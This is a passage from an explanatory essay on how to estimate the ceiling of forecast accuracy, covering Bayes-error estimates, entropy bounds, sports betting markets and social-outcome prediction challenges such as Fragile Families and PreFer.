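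Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure for settling disagreements. Suppose two forecasters differ by more than 10 points on 40% of the questions. One of them gives the higher forecast on at least half of those, or 20% of all questions. On that group their average forecasts differ by more than 10 points, so at least one average is more than 5 points from the fraction of events that happened. Shifting that forecaster's probabilities on the group so that their average matches this fraction improves their Brier score by at least 0.2 × 0.05², or 0.0005. Repeating the procedure improves one of the forecasters each time, until they agree on almost every question.

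The procedure guarantees that forecasters will end up agreeing, but not that they will be right. Two people who say 50% every day in the climate where each day's outcome is certain agree from the start, so the procedure never corrects them. Agreement among good forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are near the ceiling, because they may all lack the same information.

A forecaster who scores 0.21 on a large set of new questions, with no leakage, has shown that the ceiling is at least that good. But nobody can conclude that 0.20 is unachievable without making an assumption about untried information and methods. Yan and Rahal warn that nobody can know when all the removable error is gone, and this applies here even if the information set is fixed.

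Researchers have four main indirect methods for estimating the ceiling, each of which relies on its own assumption.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of forecasts | A calibrated forecaster's probabilities | The best expected Brier score | The forecaster uses all the available information |
| Soft labels | A probability, or a set of votes, for each case | The lowest achievable share of wrong calls | The labels match the true probabilities, or at least rank the cases correctly |
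| Entropy bound | A long sequence of past outcomes | The highest achievable share of correct calls | The estimate captures every pattern in the sequence |
| Flattening returns | The scores of increasingly sophisticated methods | The level at which scores stop improving | The methods do not all miss the same information |

### The spread of a calibrated forecaster's probabilities

If a forecaster is calibrated, the expected Brier score is the average of f(1 − f), where f is the forecast. A calibrated forecaster who says 30% half the time and 70% the other half will score about 0.21. The irreducible error could be lower than that, because someone with more information might forecast the same events more accurately.

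But 0.21 is only the score this forecaster can expect. It equals the ceiling if they have used everything in the information set, and calibration does not show that they have. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give an extreme example in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. Half the cases are "yes" and half are "no", and the two kinds can be told apart without error. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but using it to estimate the lowest achievable error rate gives 50%, when the true value is 0%.

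Overconfident forecasts make the ceiling look higher than it is. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on artificial data whose best achievable error they knew. In three of four set-ups, estimates of the unavoidable error based on the networks' own probabilities tended to be too low. The spread of forecasts is informative about the ceiling only after a check for calibration, and even then it gives only a lower bound on how much is predictable.

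### Soft labels and the Bayes error

Machine-learning researchers call the lowest achievable share of wrong calls the Bayes error. If a yes/no case has a true probability c of being a "yes", the best call is the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. Averaging over the cases gives

Bayes error = average of min(c, 1 − c)

Ishida and colleagues pointed out that anyone who has the probability c of the outcome in each case can calculate the lowest achievable error rate without training a model or even seeing the cases. The lowest achievable Brier score is the average of c(1 − c). Researchers call these probabilities soft labels, and for images they usually get them by asking many people what each picture shows and taking the share of votes.

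Ushio and colleagues proved that estimates of the Bayes error based on vote shares are never too high on average, and that the possible underestimate is largest for cases close to 50%. If 50 people vote on a case that is truly a coin flip, the smaller share of votes will average about 44%, not 50%, because the votes rarely split evenly. The bias is tiny when almost every case is clear. Ushio and colleagues showed that it was at most 0.3 percentage points for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, which they divided into animals and everything else.

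A more serious problem is that the votes may describe a different task. Ishida and colleagues used about 50 votes per photograph to estimate the Bayes error for CIFAR-10, and an image-recognition model then made fewer errors than this supposed minimum. They first suspected that the model had in effect seen the test pictures, but it also beat the estimate on a new set of similar photographs. The likelier explanation is that the voters were too uncertain because they had less information than the labels reflected. They saw only small, blurry copies of the pictures, while the original labels came from the search terms used to find the full-size versions. When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn from the votes, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

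Forecasts of future events have no real equivalent of these votes. If 100 people predict the winner of an election, and all of them think the favorite has a 60% chance, all 100 will name the favorite. The estimated error would then be 0%, even though the outcome is far from certain. Votes measure how much people disagree, which may have little to do with how uncertain the event is.

Ishida and colleagues applied the method to a real decision that happens only once. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, score each submitted paper, and the organizers then accept or reject it. The researchers averaged each paper's scores, converted the averages into calibrated probabilities of acceptance, and estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. The calculation assumes that the organizers in effect draw each decision at random, with the probability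 that the scores imply. But organizers can also read the paper and the reviewers' comments, and anyone with the same information might predict their decisions better. The estimate is best read as the error of a good forecaster who sees only the average score.

Ushio and colleagues tried to weaken the assumption. They adjusted possibly badly distorted scores with isotonic calibration, which keeps the cases in the same order and finds the probabilities that best fit the outcomes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows, provided that the original scores rank the cases exactly as the true probabilities do. This is useful if a person's scores are only too moderate or too extreme. But to rank all the cases correctly, a forecaster must have used every relevant piece of information, and whether the forecaster has done so is the point in dispute.

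*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) shows how much the choice of estimator can matter. It compares the estimated minimum error on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people labeled by emotion, with the actual error of a strong classifier. The ratio of minimum to actual error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimator, which would put the classifier either far from the limit or slightly past it. The paper concludes only that at least about a third of the error is irreducible. It also found that much of the disagreement among labelers was ordinary labeling noise, so counting all of it as real ambiguity overstates how hard the task is.

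### Entropy bounds

Entropy measures the uncertainty about the next item in a sequence, in bits. If a person is equally likely to go to any of 64 places next, the entropy is 6 bits. If they always go to the same place, it is 0. Having habits or visiting places in a regular order lowers the entropy. Fano's inequality, a result in information theory, converts the entropy into an upper limit on the share of correct guesses.

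Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used this approach to estimate how well anyone could predict where people would be an hour later. They had three months of records showing which phone tower handled each call for 50,000 people, and they dropped the 5,000 with the most missing data. A typical user's location was still unknown in about 70% of the hours, so they extrapolated to estimate the entropy of a complete record.

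They estimated the entropy with a method borrowed from file compression. A repetitive sequence compresses well, so the compressed length indicates how much new information each step adds. The typical result was 0.8 bits, as much uncertainty as a choice between 2^0.8, or 1.74, equally likely places. They then solved

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where S is the entropy, N is the number of places a person visits, Π is the highest possible share of correct guesses, and H(Π) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability Π. With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 93%, the figure for which the study became known. Simply guessing each person's most frequent location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, so Song and colleagues had a lower bound as well.

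The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that whenever the best guess is wrong, all the other places are equally likely. For a given probability of the best guess, this assumption gives the most entropy, so it also gives the best guess the highest probability consistent with S. The limit therefore depends on N. At 0.8 bits, it is 76% for two places, 93% for 64 and 95% for 1,000. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews the method, and *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) discusses the same dependence for software that guesses which item a user will want next. Within an hour, a person can't reach most of the places they ever visit, and *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) reports that accounting for this lowered the limit to between 81% and 85%.

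The estimated limit also depends on the exact question. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) analyzed phone location data from 604 people, mostly students in Copenhagen. With hourly data and areas 1.7 kilometers wide, the estimated limit was 95.5%, but guessing that the person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. For predicting which place the person would go to next, the limit fell to 71.1%, and a simple model was right 39.8% of the time. The 93% figure mostly reflects how often people stay where they are.

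Later work found a more basic problem, that actual forecasters beat the estimated limit. Han, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*, estimated a limit of about 82% for predicting which road a driver would take next, but a neural network had already reached 87.8% on the same data. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, recount that another team calculated a limit of 88% for 500,000 phone users and then got 91% right with a model that used only each person's current location. They also compared seven prediction methods on three datasets and found that neural networks exceeded the limit.

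The error comes from the entropy estimate, not Fano's inequality. Compression algorithms find patterns only gradually, and Han and colleagues' trips averaged just 35 road segments, too short for the algorithm to learn much. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the standard compression methods also miss connections between places visited far apart in time, which neural networks can learn. Both problems make the estimated entropy too high and the accuracy limit too low.

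Song and colleagues' method does not reliably give an upper or a lower bound on the ceiling, because its two errors run in opposite directions. A good compressor must predict what comes next, so its performance gives a minimum for how much is predictable. The method treats that minimum as exact, which pushes the estimated ceiling down. Its assumption about equally likely places pushes the estimate up.

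The method is even less suitable for yes/no events near chance. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 55% has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Distinguishing a limit of 50% from one of 55% would therefore require an entropy estimate with an error well under 1%. Ikanovic and Mollgaard could recover the entropy only to within 10% when half of a person's data was missing.

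### Flattening returns in football, baseball and movies

The remaining method is to compare forecasters that use progressively more information. If the simplest ones do much better than the baseline and the most sophisticated do only slightly better than the simple ones, the scores may be approaching a ceiling. The study of betting markets by Goel and colleagues is a good example because it covers thousands of events and forecasts ranging from very crude to very sophisticated. Most earlier research had tested whether markets ranked first, while Goel and colleagues measured how much better they did.

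They compared six ways to forecast whether the home team would win a professional football game:

- Two betting markets, the Las Vegas market and the online exchange TradeSports. Las Vegas bettors mostly bet on the point difference, which the researchers converted into a probability using 7,152 games from 1978 to 2008.
- Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes. The forecast was the average of all entries, and the data covered 2,017 games and 1.4 million predictions.
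- A weekly poll of 100 people recruited online during the 2008 season, at three cents per prediction. The forecast was the average among those who called themselves confident.
- A win-loss model that starts with the home team's 58% historical chance of winning and adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 75% of its games and the visitors 50%, the forecast is 58% + 12.5%, or 70.5%.
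- A baseline that gives the home team 58% every time.

The table gives Goel and colleagues' results. They reported the square root of each quantity, so the last three columns are the squares of their figures.

| Forecaster | Square root of Brier score | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.46 | 0.212 | 0.0004 | 0.029 |
| TradeSports market | 0.46 | 0.212 | 0.0025 | 0.036 |
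| Probability Sports contest | 0.47 | 0.221 | 0.0025 | 0.029 |
| Win-loss model | 0.47 | 0.221 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| Online poll | 0.47 | 0.221 | 0.0100 | 0.032 |
| Home-team baseline | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The published errors have only two decimals, so each Brier score could be off by about 0.005. The online poll's high discrimination may also be inflated, because the poll covered a single season with the games sorted into groups five points wide. Chance differences between small groups inflate both discrimination and miscalibration.

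The errors in predicting the final point difference are more precise. They were 13.3 points for the markets, 13.4 for Probability Sports, 13.7 for the win-loss model and 14.5 for the baseline. Goel and colleagues describe the win-loss model as 3% worse than the markets, since 0.4 is 3% of 13.3. But the markets improved on the baseline by only 1.2 points, and the win-loss model missed a third of that improvement. The result is similar for Brier scores, where the markets gained about 0.028 over the baseline and the win-loss model about 0.019.

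Both descriptions are correct, but they measure the gap against different totals. The 3% is the gap as a share of the total error. Most of that error comes from fumbles, injuries and other events that no one could have foreseen before the game, so even a large difference in skill is a small percentage of it. The one-third figure is the gap as a share of the improvement the markets have actually achieved. It is more useful for judging skill, although it treats the markets' score as the best possible. If the best possible Brier score were really 0.18, the markets would have made less than half of the available gain and the win-loss model about a third.

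The percentage difference between two forecasters' errors can be misleading. For 97 films, Goel and colleagues compared forecasts of opening-weekend revenue from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, with those from a model that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before a film opened. On a logarithmic scale, the error was 0.65 for the market, 0.69 for the model and 1.90 for a baseline that always predicted the average revenue. The model's error was 6% larger than the market's, twice the percentage gap in football. Yet the model achieved about 98% of the market's reduction in squared error from the baseline, compared with about two-thirds in football.

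In baseball, the win-loss model's error matched the Las Vegas market's to two decimal places, but its discrimination was about 60% of the market's.

Goel and colleagues note that their football result may not apply elsewhere. The league keeps teams evenly matched, so a baseline that ignores the teams is only slightly less accurate than better methods. Crude methods might do much worse in politics or policy, where no one arranges for outcomes to be close. To check this, they looked at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The baseline's error in those games was 15.1 points, compared with 13.5 for the win-loss model, 13.2 for the Las Vegas market and 13.0 for TradeSports. In these games, where there was more to gain over the baseline, the simple model captured more of the gain, roughly 75% to 85% of each market's improvement.

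This partly answers the objection by showing that simple methods can handle lopsided contests. But these contests are football games, and each team has a long history and a published record. The first revolution in a country or the first use of a new weapon has no such record, and Goel and colleagues had no data on events of that kind.

The football results fit the conclusion that prediction may be severely limited, but scores leveling off does not prove this by itself, because all six methods may have lacked the same useful information, such as detailed medical data on the players.

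The best argument that the football markets are near the ceiling is the money at stake. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, and anyone who found useful information missing from the odds could have profited until the odds adjusted. Goel and colleagues looked for obvious mistakes by adding team identities and a correction for home favorites to the market's forecast, and the error stayed at 13.3 points. But bettors have little reason to correct mistakes smaller than the bookmaker's fee, and they cannot bet on information that no one has collected. Most fields have no such market, so when forecasts there stop improving, we have less reason to think they have reached the ceiling.

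## What prediction challenges on social outcomes found

Where no betting market exists, researchers can organize their own competition, called a prediction challenge. The organizers give every entrant the same data, keep some of the outcomes secret, and score all the entries on the secret outcomes with the same formula. Entrants may use any method. Machine-learning researchers often compare algorithms this way, and in 2017 a team led by sociologists used a prediction challenge to find out how predictable people's lives are.

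A single team may predict badly because it picked a poor model or overlooked useful variables, but that is less likely to be the reason when a hundred teams with different training and methods all do badly. A good score in a challenge is also easier to trust, because the teams could not have fitted their models to outcomes they had not seen. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) make both points in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, their report on the 2017 challenge.

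A challenge is a form of the flattening-returns method in which many competitors, rather than one author, choose the prediction techniques. But all the competitors train on the same cases, so having too few makes every entry less accurate.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study has followed American children since their birth around 2000, mainly to learn about families formed by unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages one, three, five, nine and fifteen. By age nine, they were interviewing the child, the parents and the child's teacher. During home visits they also gave vocabulary tests, measured height and weight, and took notes on the home and neighborhood.

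In early 2017, nobody outside the study had seen the age-fifteen data, which made a contest possible. Entrants received a file on 4,242 families with 12,942 variables for each, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main caregiver was laid off, and whether the main caregiver took part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. Teams could check their scores on some of those families during the contest, but the organizers scored the rest only once, at the end.

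The organizers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best predictions had a held-out R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a typical error about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.05 to one less than 3% smaller.

An ordinary regression on four variables predicted nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. The organizers used it as a benchmark, with variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The other 12,938 variables and the work of 160 teams improved the predictions only slightly.

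The same R² can mean different amounts of improvement for different outcomes. For yes/no outcomes, R² is the Brier skill score, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that these scores are hard to compare when events differ in frequency. In the training data, 6% of families had gone through an eviction, 21% of caregivers had lost a job in a layoff, and 23% had taken job training. Always forecasting those rates gives Brier scores of about 0.056, 0.166 and 0.177. An R² of 0.05 lowers each score by 5%, which is about 0.003 for eviction, 0.008 for layoffs and 0.009 for job training.

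A real forecast, made when the children were nine, would have been even harder because no outcomes at fifteen would have been available. Entrants had those outcomes for half of the families, so they could learn how life at nine relates to life at fifteen for children of the same generation.

Researchers have published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data, yet the predictions were poor, and Salganik and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Researchers may understand children's lives less well than they thought. Prediction may be a poor test of understanding, since one can accurately describe the wealth gap between Black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth. Or the existing knowledge may be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why individual lives are hard to predict. The practical advice for agencies that use predictive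 models, such as those in child protection, is to check whether a complex model beats a simple one before paying for it.

### Why the entries resembled one another

The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For each of the six outcomes, even the two entries that differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams predicted outcomes accurately for many of the same children and badly for the same few, usually those far from the average, such as children with very high or very low grades.

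The teams' entries could be this close to one another even if the teams had not all found the same limited signal, because when little is predictable, a forecaster who wants a good score stays near the average. The variance of calibrated forecasts equals their R² times the variance of the outcomes, so at an R² of 0.05 the forecasts have only a twentieth of the outcomes' variance.

Suppose two such forecasters, each with an R² of 0.05, used unrelated clues. The average squared gap between their forecasts would be 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10, of the outcome's variance, while the gap between either forecast and the truth would be 0.95. At an R² of 0.2, the figures would be 0.4 and 0.8. Entries can therefore be much closer to each other than to the truth without sharing any information.

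For the same reason, the shared mistakes are weak evidence. Anyone who gives every family about a 6% chance of eviction will be badly wrong about the families that are evicted and nearly right about the rest.

Combining the entries is a better test. Using the clues of both imaginary forecasters could give an R² of 0.10 instead of 0.05, and even averaging their forecasts would give 0.075. Salganik and colleagues tried combining entries and gained little, which suggests that the teams had found much the same signal. The data may still have contained more signal, because every entry, and any combination of entries, would miss a pattern too faint to learn from about 2,100 families.

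### Interviews with 40 of the families

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families about the child's life. They chose many children whose grades at fifteen were far above or below the best entry's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. Two researchers conducted each interview, and the one who led it did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

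They sorted what they heard into three sources of irreducible error. The most obvious source was events that happened after the last survey the forecasters could use. Bella, for example, had a happy childhood with married parents who both had steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. By fifteen Bella was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she later dropped out of school.

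Other facts existed by age nine but the survey had missed them, including the network of people who helped Lola. Her mother was dabbling in illegal activities when Lola was young, and an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. Lola's grade average at fifteen was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. The third source of error was facts that the survey recorded too crudely, such as how badly Hennessey got along with her mother.

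The important details in the interviews differed from child to child, so the interviews did not turn up a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. For example, a wealthy family from another state mentored one child, and a landlord built a basement gym for another who was passionate about fitness.

A survey would need even more variables to capture such details, which can increase learning error. Even if an expert narrowed the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues expect exceptions where a past value of the outcome predicts the next one well, or where the forecast is for only a day or so ahead.

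The interviews cannot show how much of the error was irreducible. Some children who lose a parent keep their grades up, so even a forecaster who knew that Bella's father had died could not have been sure what would happen to her grades. Lundberg and colleagues also chose surprising cases on purpose, so the 40 families cannot be used to estimate how common such events are. The researchers say only that these events may have caused the surprises.

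### Social scientists forecasting society

Luck in individual lives mostly cancels out in population averages, but those averages are still hard to forecast because trends change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments in which social scientists forecast life satisfaction, political polarization, ideological preferences, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender-career bias. The organizers gave the entrants historical data on each trend.

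On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models. These included the historical average, a linear regression, and a random walk, which forecasts that the next value will equal the last one. The scientists were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The scientists who did better tended to have expertise in the topic, be interdisciplinary, use simpler models and base their predictions on past data.

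The tournament results are stronger evidence about the typical expert's skill than about the best achievable accuracy. Experts can match a baseline on average even if some reliably beat it, and the traits associated with accuracy suggest that some entrants did. The tournaments also covered only a few trends, and a single shock can move several of them at once, so they provided fewer independent tests than the Fragile Families challenge, which scored entries on hundreds of separate families.

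### Births in the Netherlands

The Fragile Families Challenge left open whether the entrants had too few cases. A Dutch challenge called PreFer ("Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands") tested this with data on millions of people. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes the plan to pair a "wide" survey that covers many topics with "long" government records that cover everyone.

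*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the challenge, in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the survey part, 41 teams trained models on 987 people whose outcomes they knew, and the organizers scored the models on 395 others. The survey asked about health, values, personality and whether people intended to have children. In the register part, 12 teams trained models on government records of family, work, income, education and housing for about 4 million people. The organizers chose five of these teams from the survey part, and the other seven joined through a summer school.

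The organizers scored entries with F1, which combines precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) with recall (the share of people who had a child whom the model had picked out):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, and the best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%.

| Forecast | F1, survey | F1, registers |
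|---|---|---|
| Predicts a child for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Demographic baseline (age, sex, children, partner, education) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have children, and when | 0.64 | no data |
| Transformer or language model trained on life histories | none reported | 0.57 |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated limit, if 17% of births come from failed contraception | 0.86 | 0.88 |
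| Simulated limit, if 1% of births do | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The first row follows from how common births were, at 22% of people in the survey and 15% in the registers. Sivak and colleagues report the results in the other rows.

The best entries scored three times as high as the demographic baseline, but that comparison overstates their skill. The baseline predicted a birth only when it put the probability above 50%, which is rare when births are this uncommon, whereas several teams tuned their cut-offs to maximize F1. Even predicting a birth for everyone, which takes no skill, beats this baseline. A baseline that used only people's stated plans to have children was harder to beat, and just 38% of the survey entries did so.

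The 4 million training cases in the registers did not make up for the missing question about intentions. The F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common the event is. But the organizers also linked the two sources and scored both models on the same held-out survey respondents, and the register model still had the larger squared error. Adding its predictions to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had predictions from both models.

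More cases of the same kind would probably not have helped much. When the organizers retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes, the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. For the survey model, they diminished beyond about 1,000. Different methods also performed about equally well. Both winners used ensembles of decision trees, a well-established technique, and the two register models that treated each life as a sequence scored slightly lower. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining entries in three different ways brought no improvement.

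The flat curves are better evidence than the Fragile Families organizers had, but they come from only the two winning models. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that a method that makes better use of detailed histories might keep improving with data on more people.

They also estimated a ceiling by simulation, which is possible for births because medical researchers have measured how much chance affects conception. They created artificial people with the ages, partners and intentions of real survey respondents. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years kept trying to conceive. The simulation randomly drew when each woman conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth, using rates for her age. Other people could have a child only through failed contraception.

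They then trained a model on some of the artificial people and tested it on others. The model was given every factor that mattered in the simulation except chance, so its remaining errors measured the effect of chance. The result depends on how many births come from failed contraception. The 17% figure is the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, and not all of those result from failed contraception.

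The simulated limit differs from the best score possible with the entrants' data, because the simulation assumes that everybody acts on their intention for three years. Real people separate, change their minds or put off trying, and a survey in 2020 could not have recorded that, so Sivak and colleagues think the limit is, if anything, too high. It could also be too low, because genetic or health data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. The gap between 0.76 and the limit comes partly from learning error and partly from later events, but the simulation cannot show how much comes from each.

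### life2vec and its critics

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* that more detailed data lead to a different conclusion from that of the Fragile Families Challenge. They used the Danish national registers, which cover about six million people, and wrote each person's records from 2008 to 2015 as a sequence of dated events, such as a new job, a salary payment or a diagnosis. They trained life2vec, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models), on these sequences.

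The main test of life2vec was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years after January 1, 2016. The score was a Matthews correlation adjusted for people whose outcomes were unknown, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect predictions. life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11% better than baselines that included actuarial life tables, logistic regression and simpler neural networks. If the 11% is a relative gain, the best baseline scored about 0.37, so simpler methods came close to life2vec's score with the same records.

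The published version covered ages 35 to 65, and Communications of the ACM gives its accuracy as 78.8%. That figure is easy to misread. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Matthew Salganik, who led the Fragile Families Challenge, pointed out that most people of that age survive from one year to the next, so predicting that everyone will live is already quite accurate. He praised the approach as new but said it was hard to tell how well the model does. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on actuarial science, found the results hard to interpret because actuaries give each person a risk score instead of predicting whether they will live or die.

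The 78.8% is a balanced accuracy, which averages the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model predicts correctly, so predicting survival for everyone scores only 50%. Suppose that 2% of a group will die within four years, and that a model is right about 79% of those who die and 79% of those who live. It will wrongly flag about 21% of the survivors, who far outnumber those who die, so only about 7% of the people it flags will die. That is more than three times the base rate, so the model's predictions are informative, but its forecast for any one person is still very uncertain.

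life2vec also had an easier outcome in some respects. Deaths often follow recorded illness, the Danish data included diagnoses, and the model did better for people with more health events in their records. School grades in a single term have no such warning signs. In PreFer, where entrants used the same data and the same score, a team adapted life2vec to Dutch registers and got an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the best decision-tree model. Those registers left out medical records, so the comparison does not show how the two methods would rank on mortality.

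### Language models that read life histories

Two more recent studies gave language models life histories written as text. The idea is that a model trained on a large amount of ordinary writing has already learned, for example, that an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate, so it does not have to learn this from the survey.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted an open 24-billion-parameter language model to the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. They cut off each history at a random point and had the model predict the next recorded event and the person's age when it happened.

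| Model | Next event correct | Event and age both correct | Death correctly predicted as next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 29.8% |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | 58.2% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than XGBoost at predicting the next event but more than twice as good at getting both the event and the age right. When it predicted the right event, its age estimate was off by 1.15 years on average, compared with 1.78 for XGBoost.

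These figures don't show that lives are much more predictable than the challenges suggested. Many of the events come in fixed sequences. For example, the start of military service is almost always followed by its end. The models also had to predict only which event comes next, whereas PreFer and the life2vec mortality test required predicting whether something would happen by a given date. Liu and colleagues also built the competing models themselves, so no rival team had a reason to improve XGBoost's handling of timing, the source of most of the gain.

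In *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025) turned the records of 6.9 million Swedes from 2001 to 2013 into short texts and predicted who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017. This was a yes/no question with a fixed deadline, and 13.6% moved. They trained each model on a million people and tested it on about 350,000 others.

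The models were scored on how well they ranked people, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking would score 0.136. A logistic regression on the words in the texts scored 0.409, and the best language model scored 0.467. Both had a balanced accuracy of 0.732. The language model flagged fewer people and was right about them more often, but it missed more of the people who moved.

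In the same study, one neural network scored 0.348 when it saw only each person's starting profile and 0.429 when it also saw the yearly changes in work, family, income and residence. That gain of 0.081 was larger than the 0.058 gap between logistic regression and the best language model. Stark and colleagues found in early trials that performance stopped improving before 500,000 training cases, much as it leveled off in PreFer. They trained each model only once, without tuning, so better results may be possible with the same data.

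### From "nobody did" to "nobody could"

The challenge organizers drew narrower conclusions than many readers have. Salganik and colleagues say their results apply directly to six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of families, and that predictability probably differs for other outcomes, time gaps and data. Lundberg and colleagues say they cannot draw firm conclusions about predictability in general from a single task. They expect low predictability in long-running surveys, but call this speculation that others need to test.

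Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, tested this expectation with data on British children born in one week of 1958. In 1969, when the children were eleven, their teachers rated their abilities and behavior, and the children wrote short essays imagining their lives at 25. Many later gave blood samples for genetic analysis. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a combination of machine-learning methods to predict the highest level of education each person had reached by age 33.

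| Information used | Held-out R² for education at age 33 |
|---|---|
| Parents' education | 0.12 |
| Family background, similar to the Fragile Families benchmark | 0.18 |
| Genetic scores | 0.19 |
| Essay written at age eleven | 0.26 |
| Teacher's ratings at age eleven | 0.29 |
| Essay, teacher's ratings and genetic scores together | 0.38 |

With family background alone, a combination of machine-learning methods raised R² only from the 0.18 of a simple regression to 0.19. The essay, the teacher's ratings and the genetic scores together doubled it. A score that levels off near 0.19 after many methods have been tried on the family variables would therefore reflect the limit of those variables, but it would not show that education is unpredictable.

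The study does not show that the Fragile Families teams would have done much better with essays. Educational attainment reflects years of schooling, while the Fragile Families grades came from the child's own report of a single term. The Fragile Families data already contained test scores and a teacher survey, as Wolfram acknowledges. The essays were also much less useful for motivation at school (R² of 0.08) and a measure of emotional problems (0.03). Wolfram's R² of 0.70 for cognitive ability is a measurement rather than a forecast, because the children took those tests at the same age that they wrote the essays.

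Yan and Rahal cite an early version of this study, along with life2vec, as a sign that new data and methods are beginning to make life outcomes highly predictable. Later evidence supports this claim more for data than for methods. Richer data raised the scores in the British, Swedish and Dutch studies. Newer methods brought no gain over decision trees on the Dutch registers, a modest gain in Sweden, and a large gain in Germany that was mostly in predicting timing. Even the richest data left 62% of the variation in British education unexplained.

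When every entrant in a prediction challenge scores poorly, this is stronger evidence about the limits of the data they used than about the limits of prediction in general. For births predicted from Dutch registers, many methods gave similar scores, combining them did not help, and extra cases hardly mattered, so a much better score from the same records would be surprising. The evidence is weaker for the Fragile Families data, because nobody could test whether training on more than 2,121 families would have helped. The challenges provide almost no evidence about how well life outcomes could be predicted from any data that people might one day collect.

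Organizers could test whether missing information limits accuracy by changing the data and keeping everything else the same. Yan and Rahal recommend such experiments, and Sivak and colleagues note that they can rerun their challenge on each new group of Dutch residents as the registers grow. If adding medical records raised the best score sharply, missing information would explain the earlier plateau. If the score barely moved, that would rule out only medical records as an easy way to improve it.

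## How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

A forecaster may beat the baseline by luck, and luck may also explain why adding medical records raises the best score in a prediction challenge. When the best achievable accuracy is near chance, a few surprising outcomes can affect the score more than skill does.

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes how he won a mathematics department's contest to predict the 2010 World Cup. He beat the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002 points over 64 matches. He calculates that the winner of such a contest is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the lead is more than about 0.02 points, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

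### Comparing scores question by question

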